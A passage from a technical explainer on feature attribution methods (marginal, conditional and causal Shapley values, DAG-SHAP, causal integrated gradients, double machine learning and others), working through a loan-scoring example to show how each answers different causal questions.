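The two agree if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to show how far apart they can be otherwise. The model is f = x1, so it ignores its second input, x2. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

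| Filling | v (nothing known) | v (x1 known) | v (x2 known) | v (both known) | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/4. Half of the credit therefore goes to x2, which the model never uses. Under marginal filling, x2 adds nothing in either order.

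This is consistent with the rule that a feature which adds nothing gets zero, because the rule is about v, and under conditional filling, learning x2 changes v by revealing x1. The same happens in less extreme cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the conditional Shapley values for a weighted sum of two features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. If the model gives the first feature no weight and the second a weight of β, the first still receives ρβx1/2, where ρ is the correlation between them.

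Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling with Pearl's theory. They separate the real features of a person from the inputs that somebody enters into the software. The real features may cause one another in ways that nobody knows, but the inputs are connected only to the output. Setting some inputs by hand therefore leaves the others as they were, with their usual spread and their usual correlations among themselves. So for the inputs of a model,

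E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is marginal filling. It gives the average result of intervening on the model's inputs, and calculating it doesn't require a causal diagram of the world. Conditional filling replaces this intervention with an observation, much like estimating the effect of a savings grant from people who happen to have large savings.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, found it hard to compute, and used marginal filling as an approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, marginal filling was correct, and later attempts to bring the software closer to the original definition made it worse.

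They also ran simulations in which marginal values came closer to the true contributions than conditional ones. This adds little to the argument, because the models were weighted sums and a feature's "true" contribution was its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what marginal filling calculates for such models.

Rozenfeld's argument against conditional filling goes further. With two correlated features, the conditional values equal the average of the results from assuming that the first feature causes the second and from assuming the reverse. An analyst who uses conditional filling to avoid taking a position on causes has in effect assumed causation in both directions.

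### Impossible inputs, and questions about the data

Marginal filling also has a serious drawback. It combines one person's values with another's, which can produce a person who could not exist. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes this as splicing data points together. In Janzing and colleagues' example, marginal filling runs the model on x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, a combination that never occurs. In Rozenfeld's example, the model's inputs are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and some of the spliced people are under 16 and licensed to drive.

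A model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, and the attribution averages these outputs in with the rest. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have exploited this by training models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that the explanations show no sign of discrimination.

Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that better data or a better-behaved model can reduce, but considers conditional filling wrong in principle. That position is reasonable if the aim is to describe how the software responds to any input it might receive. But a lender who wants to know how its model treats actual applicants has good reason to object to an average that includes impossible ones.

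In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the purpose. They tested each method on a task that might suit it.

The first task concerned a model they trained on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was to be expected, because the model computed a weighted sum and then converted it to a probability, and marginal values pick out the terms furthest from average. The test also changed only the entries in a record, so it did not measure whether anyone became a safer borrower.

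In the second task, which was about biology, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a type of model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also give credit to correlated genes the model didn't use. But switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes produced a similar improvement with marginal values.

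Conditional values can thus help a biologist choose candidates for laboratory testing. They can also reveal a hidden proxy. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model that predicted deaths had no access to body mass index, yet conditional filling gave the index some importance because it correlates with inputs the model did use. A lender could use the same method to look for indirect dependence on a protected characteristic, although Chen and colleagues point out that a simple check of correlations would also find it. Conditional values are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect correlations in the records, whatever the causes of those correlations. A gene with no effect on the drug response can therefore score well if it is active in the same patients as a gene that does affect it.

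### Adding a causal diagram among the features

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) raises a different objection to marginal values, that they ignore indirect effects. Its example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal values explain both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and mild for December, and most people would want the explanation to reflect that.

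Their solution is to intervene on the real features instead of the inputs, and let the consequences spread along a causal diagram:

v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)], where X now stands for the features in the world

Setting the season changes the expected temperature, so season receives credit for its indirect effect through temperature as well as for any direct effect on the prediction. Setting the temperature does not change the season. The disagreement with Janzing and colleagues is therefore over whether to imagine changing only the value given to the model or changing the real-world feature, which also changes whatever that feature affects.

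For f = x1, causal Shapley values depend on why x1 and x2 always agree. If x1 causes x2, or a third factor causes both, setting x2 does not change x1, so x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 changes x1 and therefore the output, so each feature gets 1/4. Conditional filling gives 1/4 each in all three cases because the records are the same, so it matches the causal values only in the last case.

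Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat had earlier proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use a diagram in a different way. The method keeps conditional filling but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A cause at the start of a chain receives all the credit for its indirect effects, whereas causal Shapley values share that credit between the cause and the features it acts through.

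Heskes and colleagues point out that the asymmetric version can't distinguish features that influence each other from features that share a hidden cause, and that it is sensitive to arrows that represent no effect. In their example, a model has two independent yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is "yes". When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input 1/4. If an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

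Causal Shapley values don't require a complete causal model. An analyst can sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether its members influence one another or share a hidden cause. For the bicycles, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The calculation is slower than marginal filling, and the quality of the results depends on the accuracy of the diagram. Heskes and colleagues expected people to find these explanations more natural but left testing that to later studies.

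### Dividing up one applicant's score

These choices make a large difference in the loan example. The table below gives the expected score when different features of the refused applicant are known, first with marginal filling and then with interventions whose effects spread along the causal diagram.

| Known features | Marginal | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Savings | −0.5 | −1 |
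| Credit limit | −1 | −1 |
| Income and savings | −1 | −2 |
| Income and credit limit | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| Savings and credit limit | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| All three | −2 | −2 |

For the causal entry for income, setting I = −1 lowers expected savings to −0.5 and both repayment capacity and the credit limit to −1.5, so the score is 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5 − 1.5) = −1.5. Setting the credit limit to −2 lowers the score only through its own term, because the limit doesn't affect income or savings.

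The three features can arrive in six orders. In the causal column, income adds −1.5 in the two orders where it comes first, −1 when it comes second after savings, −0.75 when it comes second after the credit limit, and −0.5 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is about −0.96. The same procedure gives the other causal values, and the table below lists them with the results of the other three methods. The conditional values assume that the chance terms follow a bell curve.

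| Shapley values | Income | Savings | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Conditional | −0.71 | −0.63 | −0.66 |
| Causal | −0.96 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| Asymmetric | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every row adds up to −2 and is correct by its own definition, but the rows disagree about the credit limit. It is the most important feature in the first row. In the last row it contributes nothing, because this applicant's limit is exactly what one would expect from their income and savings. If the limit were −3, its contribution in that row would be −0.5.

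All four methods divide the score, not repayment capacity, among the inputs, even when the calculation uses a causal diagram of the borrower's finances. The causal method assigns −0.46 to the credit limit only because the lender's formula uses it. A separate investigation is needed to find out which inputs also affect the outcome.

The values are also easy to misread as answers to what-if questions. If a clerk typed in an average income for this applicant, the score would rise by 0.5. If the applicant had always had an average income, their savings and credit limit would both have been −0.5, and the score would have risen by 1.5. The causal Shapley value of −0.96 matches neither figure because it is an average over several comparisons.

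### Edge interventions and causal integrated gradients

Two methods from 2026 try to improve on causal Shapley values. The first deals with effects that a feature inherits from its causes. In some of the orders above, savings come before income and get credit for the whole effect of having savings of −1, although half of that shortfall comes from low income. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAG-SHAP, which avoids this by intervening on the arrows of the diagram one at a time. It averages over the orders in which arrows into a feature come before arrows out of it, and credits each feature with the effects of the arrows that leave it. Savings therefore get credit only for what is left after income has had its effect.

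For the loan score this gives −1.5, −0.5 and 0, the same as the asymmetric values. The two methods differ when features interact. Asymmetric values always introduce a cause before its effects, so the cause gets no credit for its interaction with them. DAG-SHAP allows the direct arrow from the cause to the output to come last, so the cause can get some of that credit. This makes DAG-SHAP less sensitive to an arrow of zero strength, but adding one still changes the values in the yes-or-no example from 1/4 and 1/4 to 1/6 and 1/3.

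Sun and colleagues report much smaller errors with DAG-SHAP than with earlier methods. On census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, the average error was 0.12, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values. On a data set about wages it was 0.08, against 0.27 for marginal values, the next best. However, they had to construct the "correct" attributions themselves, by splitting each cause into several copies, one for each arrow, and applying asymmetric causal values to the enlarged diagram. The results show that DAG-SHAP meets its designers' criteria, but somebody who disagrees with those criteria has no reason to accept the benchmark. The method also needs a lot of computation. For 100 features and 200 arrows, a run of 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on a large server using 128 threads.

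The second method is designed for models with thousands of inputs. It builds on integrated gradients, an older technique for neural networks that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as the average case, to the case being explained. At each step, the technique measures how steeply the output changes with each feature. A feature's attribution is its average slope along the line multiplied by the feature's total change from the baseline.

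*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in each feature into the part that its causes predict and the rest. Between the average applicant and the refused one, savings fall from 0 to −1, and the fall in income accounts for half of that. The method credits this half to income and the other half to savings. If the analyst includes causal paths of two steps as well as one, the loan applicant's values are again −1.5, −0.5 and 0.

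Michiels and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data for which they knew the causal model. They ranked the features by attribution and by how much intervening on each would change the model's output, including through its effects on other features in the diagram. For features at the top of the diagram, the new method's attribution ranking matched the intervention ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes. Heskes and colleagues had demonstrated causal Shapley values on seven features. The new method was also tested on gene activity, with 2,320 to 6,941 genes, and was better than ordinary integrated gradients at finding the genes that regulate others.

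These gains come with several conditions:

- The model's output must change smoothly enough to have a slope. This rules out gradient boosting and other ensembles of decision trees.
- The analyst needs a causal diagram. In tests with faulty diagrams, missing and reversed arrows made the results worse, while superfluous arrows did almost no harm.
- If two features share a hidden cause, the method credits its influence to the features themselves.
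- The method favours features at the top of the diagram, and Michiels and colleagues advise against using it to find faults in a model.

Biologists looking for the genes that drive a process may accept these conditions, since they often know a good deal about which genes regulate which. A lender rarely has a causal diagram. If it wants to know what its own software did, marginal values are quicker and don't require one.

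### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

Attributions can mislead even when the question is only about the software. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two questions that people often use attributions to answer: whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased a little, and whether the output responds to that feature at all. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

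Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

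Suppose a score depends only on income, and an applicant scores 2 when the average is 3. Any complete method must give income a value of −1, whether a small increase in this applicant's income would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The value depends on how the model scores everyone else, whereas the question is about small changes to one case.

The theorem turns this into a general limit. Suppose somebody wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "rising" and "falling", and looks only at the attribution. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

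specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total than tossing a coin, which achieves 1. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the case, then changes them elsewhere until both produce the same attribution.

The result holds if the feature can vary around the case, the comparison data include values outside the range in question, and the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour further away. Even moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough. Weighted sums are not, so someone who knows that the loan score is a weighted sum can divide the marginal value for income, −0.5, by the applicant's distance from the average, −1, and recover the correct slope of 0.5.

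The theorem does not cover conditional and causal Shapley values, which are not linear in this sense because a feature's Shapley value can depend on the functions of other features. But with only one feature, all of these methods give the same number, so conditional and causal Shapley values can't be used to answer the question about income either.

Attributions might be more reliable for real models than for the least favourable one, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular data sets, including one about credit approval, and three image data sets. They compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular data sets, probably because they describe the model near the case,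 but were no better than guessing on images.

The remedy is for a tester to run the model on slightly changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect that a model responds to a feature, if there is a known limit L on how steep the model can be. With n random inputs within a distance δ of the case, the probability of detecting a response of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

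and there are no false alarms. If L = 1, five runs are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change in a single feature more than 90% of the time. The number grows very quickly when features have to change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000. This is still feasible for most software, and the tester gets an answer to the actual question.

Attributions still usefully summarize how far a prediction is from the average and how a stated rule divides that difference among the features. They can also suggest which features to test first, but advice on what to change should be based on the results of those tests.

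### What an attribution report should state

"The Shapley value of income" can mean −0.5 or −0.96 for the same applicant, so the number is of little use without its definition. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. The table below adapts it to the refused applicant, merges some items and adds the causal diagram.

| What to state | Example for the refused applicant |
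|---|---|
| The model and the exact output | The lender's score, −2, and not the decision or the chance of repayment |
| The features and their units | Income, savings and credit limit, measured from the average |
| The comparison | The average over all applicants, whose score is 0 |
| How the method fills in missing features | Marginal filling from the lender's records |
| The causal diagram, if the method uses one | None; for causal values, the four arrows and the evidence for each |
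| Properties the method guarantees | The values add up to −2, and an unused input gets zero |
| The accuracy of the calculation | Exact, using all eight sets of features |
| Tests of the attribution | Comparison with actual runs of the model, and with a scrambled copy of it |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | The features are correlated, so some of the filled-in applicants are unrealistic |

Replacing a model's learned weights with random ones tests whether the attribution depends on the model. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned.

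Sarpong and Commey also found published papers that read attributions as effects, for example by stating that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its Shapley value. A plain sentence next to the numbers can guard against this. For this applicant, it could read: "These figures show how your score differs from the average score, not how much your score would rise if you changed something or what would make you better able to repay."

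## Checking whether what moves the prediction also moves the outcome

The lender's score gives income, savings and the credit limit at another bank equal weights of 0.5, but their effects on repayment capacity differ. One more unit of income adds 1 directly and another 0.5 through savings, which rise with income. One more unit of savings adds 1, and a higher credit limit adds nothing.

| | Weight in the score | Weight after dropping the credit limit | Direct effect on repayment capacity | Total effect on repayment capacity |
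|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit limit | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 |

The credit limit distorts the other two weights as well as its own. Suppose two applicants have the same savings and the same limit, but one earns a unit more. The higher earner would normally have a higher limit too, so some unrecorded factor probably counts against that applicant, and the expected difference in repayment capacity is only 0.5.

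If the lender drops the credit limit and refits the score, the best formula is I + S, whose weights are the direct effects. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) give the general condition in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*. In a linear system with independent, normally distributed errors, a regression on all the direct causes of an outcome recovers each cause's direct effect. The new score predicts less well, so the lender has good reason to use the credit limit when deciding on loans but leave it out when advising applicants.

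Neither score gives income's total effect of 1.5, because both compare people with equal savings. A regression on income alone would give the total effect, which someone studying a pay rise probably wants, since people who earn more can also save more.

### When an effect on the prediction is also an effect in the world

A common way to display what a model does with one feature is the partial dependence plot. The analyst sets the feature to a chosen value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. (Marginal filling, in the calculation of Shapley values, takes the same average.) Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for this plot is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment. If g is the model, X the feature and Z all the other features, then

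- partial dependence: E_Z[g(x, Z)]
- back-door adjustment: E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_Z[E(Y | X = x, Z)]

The two agree if g gives the average outcome for every combination of inputs and Z meets the back-door criterion, so Z cannot include any feature that X affects.

For the refitted score I + S, the partial dependence plot for savings has a slope of 1, which is correct because the only other feature, income, is a common cause. The plot for income also has a slope of 1, which leaves out income's effect through savings. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing one feature while all the others keep the values they already had. Plotting total effects requires a causal model to work out how the other features would respond.

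Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices hardly changed with air pollution until it reached a fairly high level, where they dropped. Interpreting this pattern as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution does not influence the other recorded features, such as crime, and that no common cause of pollution and prices is missing from the data. Zhao and Hastie describe such assumptions as their own judgement and leave open whether the drop is causal.

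The same data show how much the choice between total and direct effects can matter. Houses further from the main employment centres cost more, and Zhao and Hastie treat this as a total effect because location is unlikely to result from the other features. But when they varied only distance in the model, predicted prices fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres. People seem willing to pay for a short journey to work, but other features of central areas, perhaps more crime, lower prices by more than the short journey raises them.

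### Which features are direct causes

An analyst may only want to know which features have any effect. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple test for this. For each record, the tester switches a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in the model, leaves the other inputs alone, and notes the change in the output. Their Theorem 1 states that the average change is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other features, under four conditions:

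- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- Every independence in the data follows from the causal diagram, and none is a coincidence in which two effects cancel out. This is the faithfulness assumption.
- The model matches the conditional probabilities in the data exactly.

The theorem doesn't require a complete causal diagram. A biologist who predicts a protein from gene activity knows that the genes act first, even without knowing how they affect one another.

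However, averaging can hide a direct cause. If a feature raises the probability of the outcome by 0.4 in one half of the population and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average change is 0. Faithfulness rules out this case if the feature is equally common in both halves, but not in general. Plotting a separate curve for each record, as Zhao and Hastie also do, would reveal the two groups. Causal Shapley values have the same weakness. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect gets a value of zero, but shows that positive and negative contributions can also cancel to zero.

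Unobserved variables are a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues' later theorems cover a hidden direct cause of the outcome that is associated with recorded features. The test then also picks out recorded features that affect the hidden cause or are affected by it. Cheng and colleagues accept both kinds as substitutes for the hidden cause. This is reasonable for checking whether a model makes sense, but risky for giving advice. For example, job security may lead people to sign long phone contracts, but signing one does not make a job more secure.

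The test can also produce plain false positives, and they arise in three ways:

- The feature affects a proxy, meaning a recorded effect of the hidden cause.
- The feature shares an unobserved cause with a proxy.
- The feature is connected to the outcome by an "inducing path", a chain running through hidden variables that no adjustment for the recorded ones can block.

A feature that is related to a proxy only in one of these ways is independent of the outcome when taken alone, so a simple independence test can detect it. That test doesn't detect false positives from inducing paths.

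Cheng and colleagues also rule out any causal reading if a hidden direct cause has no recorded cause or effect. This seems too strict, because U_Y is such a cause in the loan model and the refitted weights still equal the direct effects. Hidden causes of this kind make predictions noisier and small effects harder to detect, but they do not bias the weights.

In simulations with random diagrams, agreement between the test and the true direct causes was at least 93% when every variable was observed. Agreement was about 84% to 99% with up to six hidden variables that left traces, and 69% to 86% with hidden causes that left none. The formula for agreement, as printed, could never give less than 100%, so it can't have produced these figures. They probably measure only the share of true causes that the test found, in which case they are not evidence that false positives are rare.

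Another experiment used artificial car insurance data. A logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, both predicted the cost of repairs with 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects all belonged to direct causes. In the random forest, accident severity also had large effects, although it is not a direct cause in that data. Equally accurate models can therefore differ in how well they indicate causes.

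### Missing, intermediate and duplicated features

If a feature is an effect of the outcome, its date often shows this. A credit limit that another bank set last month cannot have caused a default last year. Unusually high accuracy is another warning sign, because a model can sometimes predict an outcome almost perfectly from one of its effects.

Hidden common causes are harder to notice. If the lender had no record of income, the best prediction from savings alone would give savings a weight of 1.4 instead of 1, because people with large savings tend to earn more. An analyst couldn't detect the error from those records, but might suspect it if the weight looked implausible to people who know the business, or if it changed when a new feature was added.

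But a weight can also change because the new feature is an intermediate step. Adding income to a model that uses savings lowers the weight of savings from 1.4 to 1, which is the correct total effect. Adding savings to a model that uses income lowers the weight of income from 1.5 to 1, which is no longer the total effect. Only the direction of the arrow between income and savings explains why the first change is an improvement and the second isn't.

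Duplicated features cause a different problem. Suppose the lender records income twice, from a payslip and from a tax return, with tiny errors in each. A model can put all the weight on either record or split it between them, and predict almost equally well. The weighting depends on chance or on regularisation, the penalty that most machine-learning software applies to favour simpler models, so a weight of zero on the payslip doesn't mean that pay has no effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. In its simulations, switching to the interventional version of SHAP did not help when the features had equal causal effects. An analyst can detect the problem by refitting the model on different samples and checking whether the ranking changes.

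### Suppressor variables

A model may also rely on a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Suppose one sensor records X1 = Y + N, where Y is the quantity to predict and N is interference, and another records only X2 = N. If Y and N are independent, X2 alone is useless for predicting Y. Yet the best model uses X2, because X1 − X2 recovers Y exactly.

X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Its weight can be the largest in the model. If the first sensor picks up the interference three times as strongly, so that X1 = Y + 3N, the best model is X1 − 3X2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that readers may assume a feature with twice the weight is twice as important.

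*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model has to adjust for age to detect unusual blood pressure. An explanation will then list age as important, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to features like age in this example, which are called suppressors. Removing a suppressor lowers the model's accuracy, so testing whether accuracy falls without the feature doesn't expose the problem.

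An attribution to X2 correctly describes the model, since entering a different X2 changes the output. But it is misleading if read as a claim about the world, because a change in the real interference affects both sensors and leaves X1 − X2 the same.

The difference matters for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be correcting another feature for a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with performance. Haufe and colleagues note that one cannot tell which from the attribution alone. The attribution's sign doesn't distinguish the two cases either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a diabetes model in which a suppressor gets negative Shapley values, as if high values of it protected people from the disease. A feature that does protect people could produce the same chart, so an analyst needs the causal diagram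 to interpret the chart.

Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. In their examples, a method called Pattern meets this standard by relating a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the sensor example, the output equals Y, which is unrelated to X2, so Pattern gives X2 zero importance. But in the loan example, Pattern would rank the credit limit first, because the limit correlates most strongly with the score. Haufe and colleagues accept that association is necessary for their purposes but not sufficient.

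Nobody knows how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) finds that various explanation methods fail to reject suppressors in simulated data, but adds that the size of the problem is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

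### A simulated subscription business

The documentation of the SHAP software contains a worked case in which several of these problems occur together. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article available since at least 2021, simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They therefore knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a gradient-boosting model to predict renewal and compared its SHAP values with those effects:

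| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive, about right | None; the economy is independent of the other causes |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | People who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Sales staff offer discounts to people who need the product less |
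| Advertising spending | None | Positive | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Calls work partly through other interactions, which get most of the credit |

A manager would probably question the positive result for bugs because it is so odd. The result for advertising is more dangerous because it is plausible. A company could spend more on advertising and discover the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

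Usage and upgrades are in the data, so the model could have used them instead of advertising, but advertising summarises the two in a single number, and regularisation favours a model that needs fewer features. Need for the product is not in the data, so the model cannot separate it from bugs and discounts.

### Double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues tried to correct the estimates with double machine learning, a method that lets an analyst use black-box models to adjust for common causes. It has three steps:

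1. Predict the feature of interest from its possible common causes with the outcome, and keep the residuals, the part that the prediction misses.
2. Predict the outcome from the same common causes, and keep those residuals too.
3. Fit a line that predicts the residuals of the outcome from the residuals of the feature. Its slope estimates the average effect.

The loan model shows why this works. To find the effect of savings on repayment capacity, the analyst adjusts for income, I. Subtracting the savings predicted from income, 0.5I, leaves the residual U_S. Subtracting the predicted repayment capacity, 1.5I, leaves U_S + U_Y. Since U_Y is independent of U_S, regressing the second residual on the first gives a slope of 1, the correct effect.

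The method worked for advertising, where it found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It failed for discounts, where it estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for every other recorded feature, because need for the product was not among those features. The bugs-reported feature has the same problem. For sales calls, the remedy was to remove the intermediate step, and a model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

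Dillon and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, it is generally safer to adjust for a feature, because failing to adjust tends to create false effects, while adjusting unnecessarily tends to hide or split real ones. This is poor advice if the feature might be an effect of the outcome. Adding the credit limit to the adjustment for income lowers the estimated effect of savings to 0.5, the weight in the original score. In the sensor example, adjusting for X1 makes interference appear to lower Y, although interference doesn't affect Y.

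If an important common cause is missing, the best solution is a randomised experiment. The company could give discounts to randomly chosen customers, which would break the link between discounts and need. If it can't do that, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. A company might email some customers to encourage them to try a new feature, introduce a change in different regions at different times, or compare customers just above and just below a cut-off.

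### Estimating effects in the world directly

Two methods from 2026 aim to estimate real effects instead of explaining a predictive model. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a very large number of artificial data sets, each generated from a random structural causal model, so that the correct effects were known. The user supplies a new table of records but no causal diagram. For each feature, the network estimates how many standard deviations the outcome would change if that feature moved from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. For the loan data, the correct answers are about 1.46 for income, 1.08 for savings and 0 for the credit limit.

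The network can do this only as far as the records contain clues about causal direction. They sometimes do, for example when relationships are linear and the chance terms do not follow a bell curve. When the relationships are linear but the chance terms do follow a bell curve, several causal models may fit the records equally well, as with the disease and its symptom. FADO's estimate is then in effect an average over those models, weighted by how common each was in training. Its causal assumptions are therefore in the training data, where they are harder for a user to inspect than in a diagram.

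On new artificial data, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. FADO's lowest figure was for linear data with Gaussian noise. Double machine learning, applied to each feature in turn, scored 0.38 to 0.57, although its designers intended it for a single chosen treatment with suitable adjustments. The test data came from the same kinds of causal model as the training data, which favours FADO.

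In small test cases, FADO correctly estimated almost no effect for features that were merely correlated with the outcome or caused by it. But it underestimated real effects, estimating 0.66 for a direct cause whose true effect was 1.33. Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking features, not for measuring effects.

Results on real data were mixed. In a marketing experiment, a retailer sent promotional emails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing this column could not affect anyone's behaviour, but FADO gave it a large effect, 1.03, and gave the email about −0.01. SHAP also ranked the copy first.

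Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a method designed for that task. These trials can't show how well FADO deals with hidden common causes, because randomisation had already removed them for the treatment. FADO's uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so in 39% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of data.

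*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) instead requires the user to state the causal assumptions. The user lists possible actions, each with a starting level and a target level. To compute the causal attribution score (CAS), the method estimates the outcome for every combination of actions, uses Shapley's formula to divide the joint effect among the actions, and converts the results into shares.

The results depend on which actions are listed. If the list includes raising income by one unit and raising savings by one unit, each contributes 1 to repayment capacity and gets a 50% share, because the method holds savings at their starting level when calculating the effect of income alone. If raising income is the only action, it contributes 1.5. Adding a higher credit limit to either list doesn't change these results, and the credit limit gets a 0% share.

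CAS depends on the usual assumptions for estimating effects from records. The actions must be well defined, every common cause must be measured, similar people must have received different combinations of actions, and the user must specify whether one person's treatment affects another's outcome. In a simulation that met these conditions, CAS had an average error of 0.107 in the shares, compared with 0.173 for a method that analyzed each action separately. This advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact, as the theory predicts.

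Georgiades and Varnava also offer a version called Feature-CAS, which shows who benefits more or less from a treatment. In data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but 2nd for explaining differences in the bonus's estimated effect. This doesn't mean that having a dependant changes how long anyone is unemployed. The ranking is also uncertain, because nobody knows the true individual effects and the estimates were unstable. For a typical person, the main run gave an effect of −0.075 on the logarithm of time unemployed, while five reruns gave an average of −0.155 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

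### A checklist for reading a model causally

Another misreading on Sarpong and Commey's list is to conclude from an attribution that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. Anyone who wants to draw that kind of conclusion can work through these steps in order:

1. State the action and the outcome. "Would a scheme that tops up savings increase repayment capacity?" is specific enough to test.
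2. Decide between the total effect and the direct effect. For most practical decisions, it is the total effect.
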